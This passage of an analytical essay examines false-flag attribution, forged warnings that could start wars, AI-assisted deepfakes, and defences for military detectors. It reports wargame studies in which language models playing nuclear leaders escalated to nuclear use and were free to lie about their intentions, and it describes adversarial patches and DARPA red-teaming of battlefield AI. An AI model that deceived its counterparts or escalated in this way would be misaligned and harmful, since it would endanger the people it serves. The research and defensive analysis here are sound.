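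An attacker will attack if its gain x is larger than r₁ − r₀, where r₁ is its chance of punishment if it attacks and r₀ is its chance if it holds back. In equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing their own strategy, and the defender's suspicions match how often each attacker attacks.

If B becomes more aggressive, p(B) rises and B looks guiltier after any alarming evidence. Everyone else looks less guilty, because the denominator of the fraction grows while their numerators stay the same. The defender therefore retaliates less against A on the same evidence, so A's r₁ falls and A will attack for a smaller gain. A may also suffer more mistaken retaliation after B's attacks, but holding back wouldn't prevent that, so A has no reason to consider it. Wolitzky told MIT News, in *A better kind of cybersecurity strategy*, that if America's first instinct is always to hit Russia and China, North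 Korea and Iran can attack with impunity.

This does not lead to a runaway spiral, because suspicion is relative. If every attacker doubled its attacks, each would look at least as guilty as before and would face at least as much retaliation. Baliga and colleagues prove that the model has exactly one equilibrium. If the evidence is equally good against everyone, attackers in that equilibrium differ less in how often they attack than in how much they want to. The most aggressive attacker faces the most retaliation, so it has to be choosier about when to attack, and it draws suspicion away from quieter ones.

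### A and B

Suppose an attack has certainly taken place and either A or B did it. A attacks with a chance of 0.1 and B with a chance of 0.3. The evidence points to B 80% of the time when B is guilty and 15% of the time when A is. If it points to B, the chance that B did it is 0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.15), or 94%. A then learns to imitate B, and later attacks more often because it is better hidden:

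| | Chance that A attacks | Evidence points to B when A is guilty | Chance that B did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A acts as itself | 0.1 | 15% | 94% |
| A imitates B | 0.1 | 70% | 77% |
| A imitates B and attacks as often | 0.3 | 70% | 53% |

A defender who needs to be 75% sure would still strike B at 77% confidence, and B would be innocent in nearly a quarter of those strikes. At 53%, the defender would hold back, which protects B from mistaken punishment but also lets B attack without retaliation.

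The defender never punishes A in this example. Even before the imitation, evidence pointing to A would have meant only a 59% chance that A did it, because B attacked three times as often. (The example sets the attack rates by hand. In the full model they would follow from what each side stands to gain.)

### Better evidence that weakens deterrence

Better attribution often deters more attacks. In the model, reducing false alarms always improves deterrence. So does detecting more attacks, provided that the defender identifies culprits as accurately as before, or that the newly detected attacks could not lead it to punish the wrong party.

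A defender may be better off missing an attack than detecting it and suspecting the wrong party. If the evidence is too weak to get the real attacker punished, that attacker escapes either way, but detecting the attack also makes the evidence against everyone else less reliable. For example, after Solar Sunrise, American officials had reason to doubt that they could tell an Iraqi intrusion from a teenager's, which might have made them slower to respond to a real Iraqi one.

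Detecting more attacks can backfire if the new detections are hard to attribute. In an invented example, Israel and Saudi Arabia are suspected of attacking Iran, which retaliates only if it is at least 75% sure who attacked. At first, Iran misses a third of Israel's attacks, but evidence pointing to Saudi Arabia is always correct. Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%. Iran then starts detecting the Israeli attacks it had missed, but they look Saudi. Evidence pointing to Saudi Arabia is now correct only 38% of the time, so Iran stops acting on it and Saudi Arabia attacks at every opportunity. Because some Saudi attacks look Israeli, the reliability of evidence pointing to Israel also falls, from 76% to 62%. Iran stops retaliating altogether, and Israel and Saudi Arabia both attack whenever they can.

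More certainty can also do harm. In another example, the United States discovers a snippet of code that only North Korean hackers use. It finds the snippet in just a quarter of North Korean attacks, but an incident without it now looks more like a false alarm. The United States retaliates less often after such incidents, so North Korea attacks at 33% of its opportunities instead of 25%. This happens only because North Korea knows what American investigators look for. According to the paper, an improvement that attackers don't know about can only help the defender.

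### Whom to imitate

In an extension of the model, one attacker can disguise its attacks as someone else's. Other things being equal, it does best to imitate a suspect that attacks often and is easy to detect, identify and copy. Evidence against a suspect who is easy to identify is usually right, so the defender is more willing to believe it.

In 2009 researchers traced a spying operation called GhostNet to computers in China, but noted that another state might have run it from there to mislead them. Baliga and colleagues think fear of such false flags is a key reason the United States has been so reluctant to retaliate for attacks traced to China. The same doubt helps China deny attacks it did carry out.

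The imitator in the model only wants to avoid punishment, so it succeeds if the defender is too confused to act. An attacker who wants the imitated state punished needs the defender to stay confident enough to retaliate. Baliga was describing this second kind of attacker when he said that anyone hoping for a war between the United States and China has "every reason" to fake a Chinese hack (Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018)).

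### Promising to retaliate

A government that decides case by case whether to retaliate considers only the attack that has already happened. If it could commit to a policy in advance, perhaps through a doctrine that binds its commanders, it could also consider the attacks that the policy would prevent. Under the best commitment in the model, each attacker attacks as often as it would without the commitment, or less often. The defender retaliates more after some kinds of evidence, but not necessarily after all kinds.

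In the paper's example, a defender without a commitment retaliates half the time, whether the evidence is vague or strong. The best commitment is to ignore vague evidence and retaliate three quarters of the time after strong evidence, which halves the number of attacks. (The paper gives the attack rates as 1 and 1/4, but the first is per opportunity and the second is overall.) Because there are fewer attacks, the chance that vague evidence comes from a real attack falls from 50% to 25%.

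Strong evidence becomes weaker for the same reason, falling from 75% to 50%. Under the best policy, half of all strikes therefore hit an innocent party, compared with 37.5% without the commitment. The total number of mistaken strikes still falls by a quarter because there are fewer strikes overall. This tradeoff is worthwhile if a mistaken strike causes a modest, fixed loss, as it does in the model.

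The paper criticises the 2018 US cyber strategy for concentrating on Russia and China. It recommends firmer retaliation against the attackers it would deter most, including states whose attacks are easy to attribute. Those states are also the most attractive to imitate. The paper adds that a state is easier to deter if others aren't mimicking it, but it analyses commitment to retaliate and imitation separately, so it doesn't show how a forger would respond to the commitment. If a state publicly promised to retaliate after the clearest evidence, a forger would know which evidence to copy.

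Attackers also have to believe the promise. *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2019) studies a related problem, in which nobody can verify a defender's claims about its power to retaliate. The defender can never be fully truthful in equilibrium, because a weak defender would always copy a strong one's claims. Vague claims can still deter some attacks. But in some cases the defender does better by using its claims to encourage attacks, partly because it then retaliates by mistake less often.

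### When an alliance votes

An alliance has to combine several governments' judgements. Aambø treats the vote as a classifier that can fail to answer a real attack or retaliate when the adversary did nothing, including when someone else carried out the attack. The number of votes required acts as the threshold. If each of n members votes to retaliate with probability p after a real attack, and the rule requires k votes, the chance of retaliation is

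R = Σ C(n, m) pᵐ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵐ, summed from m = k to n,

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m members out of n. Replacing p with q, the chance that a member votes to retaliate when the adversary did nothing, gives the chance F of mistaken retaliation. In Aambø's most favourable case, with four members, p is 85% and q is 5%:

| Votes required | Retaliates after a real attack (R) | Retaliates by mistake (F) |
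|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 18.5% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 89.0% | 0.05% |
| 4 | 52.2% | 0.0006% |

Aambø compared seven ways of weighting the votes across 14 invented sets of probabilities. Equal votes did best on average, and giving one member all the power did worst. With equal votes, requiring two of the four members to vote for retaliation usually worked best. Aambø calls this majority rule, although a majority of four is three. Excluding one set in which the members were almost guessing, members using this rule retaliated after about 92% of real attacks and by mistake in about 12% of the other cases.

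A 12% chance of mistaken retaliation is alarming in a paper about nuclear alliances. It arises partly because "best" was defined as the largest R − F, which treats a mistaken retaliation as no worse than a failure to retaliate. In the case shown in the table, assuming real attacks and false ones are equally common, requiring three votes is better than requiring two if a mistaken retaliation is more than about seven times as bad as a failure to retaliate.

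The low figures for F also depend on the model's unrealistic assumption that allies make their mistakes independently. If all four see the same convincing forgery, they would retaliate 98.8% of the time under the two-vote rule, the same rate as after a real attack. Even requiring a unanimous vote would prevent only about half of these mistaken strikes, and would leave about half of real attacks unanswered.

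### When an adversary shapes the evidence

Baliga and colleagues assume that the defender knows how often its evidence is misleading, including how often one attacker imitates another. But a real forger would try to keep a new technique secret. A defender who knew neither that A was imitating B nor that A had begun to attack more would be 94% sure of B's guilt in every row of the two-suspect table. In the last row, 47% of its strikes on B would be mistaken. Past error rates may also become less useful if AI agents make imitation easy, although the experiment by Balassone and colleagues gave only modest support for that.

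This changes some of the model's results more than others. An aggressive suspect still makes it easier for others to attack without being blamed, perhaps more so if the defender relies on reputation. The finding that it can be better to miss an attack than to blame the wrong party also holds up well. Better detection is less certain to help, because a forger can make the newly detected attacks look like someone else's. The North Korean snippet would be the most dangerous evidence. In the model, only North Korea can produce it, so the United States retaliates every time it appears. Anyone who copied it could get North Korea punished.

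The defender also has a complete list of suspects. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, notes that attribution games generally share this feature. Real defenders may lack such a list. In 1998, for example, the Pentagon presumably did not have the three teenagers on its list. If an unsuspected C attacks as often as A does at first, and looks like B 70% of the time, the true chance that B is guilty is 74%, just below the level needed to strike. A defender who considers only A and B still calculates 94%.

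Attackers in the model are rational and care only about their own gains and punishments. But a firm commitment to retaliate gives a forger who wants B punished an incentive to attack.

The defender may not be so rational either. Pischedda, Cheon and Moller (2024), in *Can you have it both ways?*, had people read about an imaginary terrorist attack that nobody had claimed, and that intelligence agencies and the media thought was probably the work of a particular group. They then asked who was behind it. People were more likely to confidently blame the group if their own country was the victim, partly because they were angrier. Leaders can be more patient. After the bombing of the destroyer USS *Cole* in 2000, Presidents Clinton and Bush both suspected al-Qaeda but did not retaliate, because they lacked firm proof.

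The assumption that matters most for war is that a mistaken strike carries a fixed penalty and the innocent party never hits back. A defender that foresees escalation can be modeled with a higher penalty. At ten times the original penalty, a defender with y = 0.25 would have to be 97.5% sure before striking, so it would not retaliate even in the 94% case, and attackers would become bolder. A defender that does not foresee escalation will still strike when it is 77% sure.

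Escalation also complicates the paper's conclusion that adding a more destructive weapon to the defender's options always improves deterrence. The model allows such a weapon to be more harmful when misused, but it assumes the defender won't use it when the evidence is poor. A defender deceived by a forgery would think its evidence was good. Retaliation for hacking has already included military force. In 2019, Israel bombed a building that it said housed Hamas hackers.

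Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky warn in an opinion piece, *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, that hitting back hard after every cyberattack could lead to a catastrophic conflict. In their 2020 paper, they also raise the possibility that misattribution could keep a conflict from spreading, because a state struck by mistake may not know who attacked it and so may not respond. That is plausible if the retaliation is a covert cyberattack, but a state hit by missiles can usually tell where they came from.

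## Whether such deception could start a war

A government that strikes the wrong country starts a war only if that country responds with force and both sides keep fighting. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a detector is easy to fool, but not whether a deceiver could drive two governments to war. Arguments about that question therefore rest on history, invented scenarios and a few simulations.

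### Four routes to war

An accidental war would begin with an event that nobody ordered, such as an equipment fault or an unauthorised launch. On 24 November 1961, during the Berlin crisis, a system failure at NORAD made it seem for four minutes that the United States was under nuclear attack. *Accidental War*, an early-1960s essay by Goldstein and Miller, quotes a newspaper account of crews rushing planes loaded with hydrogen bombs onto runways around the world. If those planes had attacked, the war would have been accidental.

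An inadvertent war starts when one side misreads an action the other chose to take. In October 1962, American warships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine off Cuba to make it surface. Its captain, who had lost contact with Moscow, reportedly thought war might have begun and considered firing a nuclear torpedo. A deliberate war is one that a government means to start, as Egypt did in October 1973.

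In a catalytic war, a third party provokes two others to fight. Catherine the Great of Russia wanted one in 1791. She told her secretary that she was racking her brains for a way to push Austria and Prussia into French affairs, so that she would be free to act. Both were at war with France a year later, though for reasons that had little to do with her.

An induced false alarm could lead to more than one of these kinds of war. If a third party forged the warning, the war would be catalytic. If one of the two rivals forged it, hoping that the other would fire first and take the blame, the war would be deliberate but look like an accident. In either case, the deceived state would believe it was defending itself.

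In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, questioned whether any war could be purely accidental. "Accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war," he wrote. A meteor on a radar screen can only prompt a decision, so preventing war means constraining decisions as well as preventing accidents. A forged warning likewise does no harm unless someone acts on it.

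### From small nuclear powers to anyone with a phone

During the Cold War, people who worried about catalytic war mostly imagined a small or new nuclear power deliberately setting the United States and the Soviet Union against each other. The name comes from chemistry, where a catalyst starts a reaction and comes out unchanged. Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* has a version of the idea. In Schelling's retelling, Albania bombs Naples, an unknown attacker bombs Tel Aviv, Egypt bombs Washington, and the Americans retaliate against Russia.

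Many strategists thought a catalytic war was unworkable because the instigator would need a nuclear weapon, a way to deliver it without being identified, and some reason to think that the resulting war would spare its own country.

Johnson (2021), in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, argues that the instigator no longer needs nuclear weapons, because a state without them or a non-state group could manipulate the information that nuclear-armed governments rely on. Johnson thinks this is becoming more accessible than building even a crude bomb. Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), a favourable review of Johnson's later book on the subject, explains that many more actors could therefore affect whether existing nuclear weapons are used, even if no more countries acquire them.

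Johnson's article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy, describes three fictional scenarios. In one, a group deceives two nuclear-armed rivals at once, so that each thinks the other is attacking. In another, a country strikes first after false satellite images spread online that seem to show its rival moving mobile nuclear missiles. In the last, hired hackers slip a deepfake, a realistic fake video, into the material that a country's AI-assisted intelligence system analyses. The video shows a neighbour's generals planning an attack.

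The article also describes ways the second plot could fail. Software might expose the fake, or the accused government might privately reassure its rival. Johnson accepts that an attack on early-warning satellites and radars is probably beyond less sophisticated groups, but he expects AI to make it easier.

The scenarios illustrate what a catalytic war might look like, but they are not evidence that one is likely, because each assumes the hardest part. In the first, for example, one state is "convinced" that the other is responsible and attacks. None of the real incidents in the article, including the false story that drew a nuclear warning from Pakistan's defence minister in 2016, led to the use of force.

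A better precedent is a hoax phone call made on 28 November 2008, while gunmen were still attacking Mumbai. The caller pretended to be India's foreign minister and threatened Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, with war. In response, Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons, put its air force on high alert. The newspaper Dawn later reported that the caller was Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant in a Pakistani prison. No AI or threat detector was involved, and neither country attacked the other, but software that clones voices would make such a call easier today.

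For a deception of this kind to end in war, five things have to be true:

1. Someone gains from a false warning.
2. They can reach the detector and understand it well enough to fool it.
3. Other sources do not contradict the warning in time.
4. Leaders believe it.
5. They respond with force, and the other side answers.

### Motive and means

The cases of Sheikh and Catherine the Great are good evidence that some people want their enemies or rivals to fight each other. A government might also want a pretext for a war it has already decided on, and a group with apocalyptic beliefs might welcome any war.

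But most attackers, including armies, smugglers and spies, usually want detectors to miss them, which is one reason researchers have studied evasion much more than induced false alarms. An instigator would also suffer from the war, because a large nuclear exchange would ruin trade and harvests far from the targets. If a state were found to have instigated the war, it would have made two nuclear-armed enemies.

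Governments have the most to lose from starting a war this way, and they also have the best hackers, transmitters and intelligence services. People like Sheikh have the least to lose but almost none of these resources. The people most willing to start a war by deception are therefore usually the least able to, so it would be a mistake to estimate motive and means separately, as though the same actor had both.

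Specialists differ on how hard it is to break into nuclear command systems. IDA, a research organisation that advises the Pentagon, recommends openly assuming that hostile actors "can and will compromise" these systems without an armed conflict. The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* accepts that most nuclear-armed states have some ability to penetrate them, but says the difficulty of gaining remote access and covert control "cannot be overstated".

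These views are compatible. IDA is giving planners a prudent assumption, and a network is compromised even if a spy can only read its messages. To cause a false alarm, the intruder would also have to insert a fake launch that both the software and the operators would accept, and keep the insertion secret. A deceiver outside the network who uses fake images, ship positions or phone calls avoids that difficulty but can usually forge only weaker evidence.

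### Checking the warning, and believing it

*How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Dumbacher, 2025) describes how American officials would check a warning of attack. They might look at satellite data on known military sites, recent statements by foreign leaders, social media, and foreign news. A forger could flood social media with false reports, but satellite data would be much harder to fake.

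A victim can easily check a hoax about a place it controls, such as the faked pictures of wrecked American bases. In 2014, people in a Louisiana parish received text messages about toxic fumes from an explosion at a chemical plant. Fake news pages repeated the story, and a video seemed to show an Islamic State fighter beside footage of the blast. Johnson uses the hoax to illustrate the danger of fabricated media, but it was exposed within hours because the plant was still standing.

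A government falsely accused of moving its missiles can deny it, but a government preparing an attack would deny it too, so the denial proves little. Showing that the missiles are still in their garages would be far more persuasive. Schelling suggested keeping observers available whom a country could invite in a crisis to look and report home.

*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) makes a stronger claim under the heading "Confident attribution becomes impossible". It notes that launch-detecting satellites and nuclear forensics now leave a nuclear attacker little hope of escaping blame, but suggests that AI might change this. That seems too pessimistic about physical evidence. AI may help someone forge a report about a missile, but it does not remove the missile's heat trail or change the composition of its fallout.

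A warning that officials doubt may still reach a leader who believes it. US law does not require a president to consult anyone before ordering the use of nuclear weapons, as Dumbacher explains, and President Trump sees deepfakes on his phone and sometimes reposts them. Johnson cites research suggesting that people accept a fake mainly because it fits what they already believe, not because they are gullible. A forgery would therefore be most likely to convince a leader who already expected an attack.

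Deception can work badly on everyone else. A few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a deepfake showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms. Millions could have seen it, but Zelensky denied it almost at once, and no unit is known to have surrendered because of it. Whoever made it, possibly Russia, wanted soldiers to believe something that contradicted everything else their president was doing.

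### Force, and an answer

Nuclear weapons have not stopped governments from using force on disputed evidence. In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement and called for a neutral inquiry. Two weeks later India struck targets in Pakistan, Pakistan hit back, and the fighting lasted four days. In *Nuclear Opportunism and the Strategic Ceiling*, Park (2026) cites this conflict, the war between Israel and Iran, and the war in Ukraine as signs that the threshold for conventional war has fallen where at least one side has nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed backer.

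The fighting between India and Pakistan also stopped well short of nuclear use, which fits the older theory of the nuclear revolution. Under this theory, neither side can win a major nuclear war, so both have strong reasons to avoid one. Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours military restraint, concludes that such a war is possible but that the terror of it makes it highly unlikely. *Just Like Yesterday: New Critiques of the Nuclear Revolution* (2023) examines work by scholars who doubt the theory and finds that parts of it support the claim that fear of inadvertent escalation restrains states. It suggests that war will probably remain unlikely where that fear lasts.

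States have often held back after attacks whose authors denied them or were hard to identify:

- In 2010 an explosion sank the South Korean warship *Cheonan* and killed 46 sailors. An international investigation blamed a North Korean torpedo. North Korea denied it, and South Korea cut off most trade but did not strike back.
- In 2019 drones and missiles hit Saudi oil plants and briefly halved the country's output. Yemen's Houthi movement claimed the attack, while the United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran. Neither openly launched a military strike in return.
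- In March 2022 an Indian missile flew into Pakistan and crashed without killing anyone. Pakistan protested and demanded an explanation, and two days later India said that it had fired the missile by accident.

The last case is the most reassuring, because a real missile from a nuclear-armed rival is about as alarming as evidence can be. But there was only one missile, it did little damage, and relations were fairly calm. Doubt alone cannot explain South Korea's restraint, because its government was confident it knew the culprit and also had to consider the artillery pointed at Seoul.

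One counterexample is the American battleship *Maine*, which exploded in Havana harbour in February 1898. Many Americans blamed Spain, and the two countries were at war by the end of April. A later US Navy study found that the likely cause was a fire in the ship's own coal store. Nobody is known to have staged the explosion, and it was one of several causes of the war, but it shows that a mistaken attribution can help start a war even when a government has two months to think.

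### Minutes to decide

Under a policy of launch on warning, a state fires its missiles when its sensors indicate an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. Dumbacher writes that American and Russian forces are both prepared to do this. An intercontinental missile takes up to half an hour to reach its target, and detecting it, checking the warning and briefing the leader use up part of that time, leaving the leader only minutes to decide. Nobody can recall a missile after launch. US forces are prepared to launch on warning, but US policy also allows the president to wait until after a nuclear weapon has struck.

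Schelling explained in 1960 that a government can wait for better evidence if striking an hour earlier brings no advantage and striking an hour later brings no disadvantage. A false alarm becomes dangerous only when leaders think they must use their weapons at once or lose them. Each side also knows that its enemy may feel the same urgency, which gives it a further reason to hurry.

A system with more accidents can therefore be less likely to cause a war. Schelling's example was keeping some nuclear bombers in the air. More of them might crash, but a surprise attack could not destroy them on the ground, so their owner had less need to react quickly to an ambiguous signal. The enemy, knowing this, also had a little less need to react quickly.

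AI could increase this urgency without anyone being deceived. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that some kinds of automation may leave less time for verification and political judgement. Johnson, in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, raises the possibility that AI could make states less confident that they could retaliate after a first strike, partly by helping an enemy track mobile missile launchers. States with these doubts, perhaps North Korea or China, might automate more of their forces in response. Both changes would help a forger.

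An enemy's intentions are also harder to judge when weapons and sensors serve both nuclear and conventional missions. China's DF-26 missile, for instance, can carry either kind of warhead, so correctly detecting the missile doesn't reveal whether it is nuclear-armed. If a satellite that supports both kinds of mission fails during a conventional war, its owner may wonder whether the enemy is preparing a nuclear attack.

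*Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* identifies three ways in which a state could wrongly conclude that its nuclear forces were under cyberattack. It could mistake spying for sabotage. Malware aimed at conventional systems could accidentally spread to nuclear ones. Or a third party could break in, and the state could blame the rival it was already confronting. In the third case, a real intrusion into the right network at the right time might frighten the victim into assuming the worst, without the deceiver having to fake any missiles.

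### Multiplying the steps

If each of the five conditions for war has an even chance of being met, given that the ones before it have been, the chance of all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Even at 80% each, the chance is only about 33%. A war can therefore be unlikely even when every step towards it is plausible.

But the steps are connected, and a crisis changes several of them together. The figures below are invented, and each assumes that everything in the rows above it has already happened:

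| | Calm month | Crisis month |
|---|---|---|
| Someone attempts a forgery | 1% | 3% |
| It reaches the detector and fools it | 20% | 20% |
| Nothing contradicts it in time | 10% | 40% |
| Leaders believe it | 10% | 50% |
| They use force and the other side answers | 5% | 40% |
| All five | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 2,100 |

No single entry rises more than eightfold in a crisis, but the chance of war rises 480-fold. If one month in ten is a crisis, the chance of war in a random month is about 1 in 20,000, and 98% of that comes from the crisis months. An analyst who averaged each row over calm and crisis months and then multiplied the averages would get about 1 in 270,000, which is 13 times too low even though each average is correct.

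Some of the steps depend on each other even in calm times. Leaders will probably believe a forgery good enough to survive comparison with other sources, so an estimate of how likely they are to believe it will be too low if it is based on ordinary fakes.

A crisis may also make some steps less likely. Leaders pay closer attention, talk to each other more, and can become very frightened of what a mistake would do, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did in 1962. If fear made them more cautious, the last row would rise less than the table suggests, or might even fall. Researchers have a similar dispute about whether cyber operations cause escalation. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) combines work from both sides and examines how the danger differs between relative peace and impending war. A government might tolerate an intrusion in an ordinary year but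 view it very differently when troops are already moving.

Nobody knows the real numbers. Goldstein and Miller thought it impossible to quantify the human errors, mechanical failures and misunderstandings that might cause an accidental war. Others have kept trying, including Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*. The arithmetic here is useful mainly for showing which inputs an estimate is most sensitive to. Doubling the number of attempted forgeries would double the risk, but anything that turned calm months into crises would multiply it by hundreds.

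(The table also stops at an exchange of force. A nuclear war would require at least one further decision, and the four days of fighting in 2025 ended without it.)

### AI models in charge of a crisis

Some researchers have tested whether language models escalate simulated crises. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced what they intended to do, and were free to lie.

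Payne observed what followed 268 nuclear-level actions, which included alerts and threats as well as strikes. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of these actions, and after 18% of those that reached the level of tactical nuclear use. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, so when models de-escalated, they only became less aggressive.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. This suggests that deadlines made it more likely to use them, but the deadlines came with particular scenarios, and Payne acknowledges that the two effects cannot be fully separated. A deadline in these games was also a final turn, after which a losing side could not recover. An officer with five minutes to check a warning is under a different kind of pressure, which comes from not knowing whether there is an attack.

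The study's accidents are the part most relevant to false warnings. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one. Opponents could not tell that the change was unintended, much as a government cannot see whether a rival's missile was fired by mistake. At least one accident occurred in 86% of the games. Both times GPT-5.2 started an all-out nuclear war, it had chosen a less extreme action and an accident had raised it to the maximum. However, these attacks did happen in the game, and players never received a report of an attack that had not taken place.

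Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial", with fictional states and set conditions for winning, and says nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The models played leaders rather than advisers, and there were no human players to compare them with. Newer models have since replaced all three. The 25% figure is good evidence of how those models played this game but weak evidence of how a real government would act on AI advice.

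*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) tested whether simple changes could make a model escalate less. One small model, Mistral-7B, played eight countries over 14 simulated days, and each action was scored from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. With the ordinary settings, countries averaged 6.37. Reducing the randomness of the model's output to almost nothing cut the score by 48% from that average, to 3.33. Asking the model to think about ways to de-escalate before it acted cut it by 57% from the same average, to 2.76.

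Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, that an aggressive default depends partly on settings and instructions. It used a single model and a neutral starting situation, with ten runs for each setting. Tension still rose over the 14 days, but more slowly. The instruction also eliminated nuclear actions, but the ten ordinary runs had included only about six (0.08 per country per run, with eight countries). The researchers did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their aims.

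Neither study tests a deceived detector. Such a test would have to give an AI adviser a forged warning, sometimes with evidence that contradicts it, and compare the adviser's response with its advice after a real attack. Without that comparison, an adviser that always urges calm would do very well, even though its advice could be disastrous in a real attack.

### How AI might prevent such a war

The same technology could also make these wars less likely. Johnson's Modern War Institute article reports that several experts expect AI to strengthen nuclear safety by reducing information overload and processing intelligence faster. If software cuts the time needed to interpret a radar track from three minutes to a few seconds, a leader with ten minutes to decide gains almost three minutes to ask questions. Software can also run more checks than a watch team could in the same time, such as comparing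 a picture with last week's satellite images, or an alleged speech with hours of genuine recordings.

It could also help against honest mistakes. A program that compared the report on the Chinese ship with the manifest it was based on might have found the error before any aircraft took off. Johnson suggests that governments could use social media to check a threat independently and to spread accurate information quickly, although a forger would be using the same platforms.

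*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that AI-generated disinformation will probably make crises somewhat harder to calm, but that better early warning and communication could offset or even reverse this if governments deploy the tools in time. It also notes that rivals managed to de-escalate under great pressure during the Cold War. It concludes that AI is "somewhat likely" to make war between great powers more probable by drawing them into smaller conflicts, but leaves the objections unresolved. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) expresses more concern about third parties, who could use advanced AI for deception and propaganda on a broad scale.

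The optimistic case could fail for two reasons. Governments may use the minutes that AI saves to act sooner instead of checking longer, particularly if they think their rivals are doing so. Exposing a forgery also helps only if the frightened side trusts whoever exposes it. If India had used software in 2008 to find that the voice on the telephone was not its minister's, Pakistan would still have had to decide whether to believe India. Pakistan would have had much more reason to trust an analysis by its own experts, or one that both countries could repeat for themselves.

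## Making detectors harder to fool and responses easier to stop

Pakistan might have been safer during the hoax call of 2008 if its president had taken such calls only on a line that a prisoner could not fake. A military that relies on AI can add similar protections at several points, from training the model to giving the order to fire. Every defence has drawbacks, and attackers who know about a defence will look for a way around it.

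### Training a model to expect tampering

In robust training, engineers alter the examples a model learns from so that it depends less on details an attacker could change. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) developed a version for aerial cameras, whose owners often have only a few hundred labelled pictures of the place they want to watch. In part of the training, they black out everything except the cars so that the model learns to ignore the background. They also put squares of random pixels on the cars so that it learns to recognise a car with something odd on its roof. Neither step needs more labels than ordinary training.

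They trained a detector on 780 pictures of a side street and tested it on 63 others, using patches designed to hide cars. One attacker could design a patch using only the original, undefended model, while the other could use the defended model. The table gives the detector's average confidence that a real car is present. The usual threshold for reporting a car is 0.5.

| Training | No patch | Attacker does not know the defence | Attacker knows the defence |
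|---|---|---|---|
| None for this site | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Ordinary | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

ARMOR slightly lowers the model's confidence on clean pictures but keeps it much higher under attack. It is not a complete defence, because average confidence fell to 0.48, just below the threshold, when the informed attacker designed a patch from scratch instead of starting from one that worked on the undefended model.

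Printed patches on real car roofs gave similar results. Against an attacker who did not know the defence, average confidence was 0.75 with ARMOR and 0.38 with ordinary training. The method did worse on moving cars. In a test with palm-sized toy cars without patches, motion blur cut ARMOR's confidence to 0.65, while the ordinary model's confidence stayed at 0.95.

These tests measured evasion. The team did not test whether a patch on an empty road could make the model report a car, but one of their intermediate results suggests that this is worth testing. After training with blacked-out backgrounds, and before the final stage, the model reported many cars that did not exist. The researchers had predicted this, because a model that has seen only cars on black can learn to treat anything that isn't black as a car. Mixing ordinary pictures back in largely solved the problem. Training a model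 to find hidden objects can therefore make false alarms more common, and a buyer who tested only for hidden objects would not find out.

### A red team on the test range

Battlefield conditions are very different from tests on side streets and with toy cars. According to the *SABER* programme page of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, nobody has practically demonstrated adversarial attacks in operational settings, so the risks to battlefield AI remain largely unknown. SABER is a 24-month programme meant to clarify those risks by assembling a red team, a group that plays the adversary, and having it attack military AI on test ranges.

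The red team can combine printed patterns, poisoned training data, hacking and jamming. Its access to information about the target will range from full to almost none, so the exercises could show how well secrecy protects real equipment. RAND could test the effect of secrecy only on a small classifier of everyday pictures.

In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian (2025) describes how DARPA planned to score two series of exercises. The red team tries to reduce the average speed of a self-driving ground vehicle in the first series and to make a drone fail its missions in the second. The score also accounts for each attack's preparation time and cost.

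DARPA does not measure false alarms separately. A phantom obstacle that made the vehicle brake would improve the red team's score, but so would confusing the vehicle about its location, and the average speed would not show which had happened. One of Bastian's slides shows a decoy next to a camouflaged target, so the red team may well try to create false targets. DARPA would need to count false alarms separately to learn how easily an adversary could cause them.

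DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) states that the programme "is not interested in defense", although the red team will share its findings with the teams whose systems it attacks. SABER also excludes generative models, such as the chatbot behind the false report on the Chinese ship. DARPA expected to start the programme in November 2025, and the software company Kitware has a $4 million contract to lead work on physical attacks. No results are public, and outsiders may learn little because participants in the exercises need a secret clearance and DARPA must approve anything they publish. Red-team findings also go out of date, because a retrained model may have new weaknesses.

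### Combining sensors

A pattern that fools a camera has no effect on a radar, so a deceiver who faces both must fool each one separately. DARPA told SABER's bidders they would have to consider effects on several sensors, including cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Small drones cannot carry many sensors, and the drone in SABER has a camera and perhaps a thermal imager.

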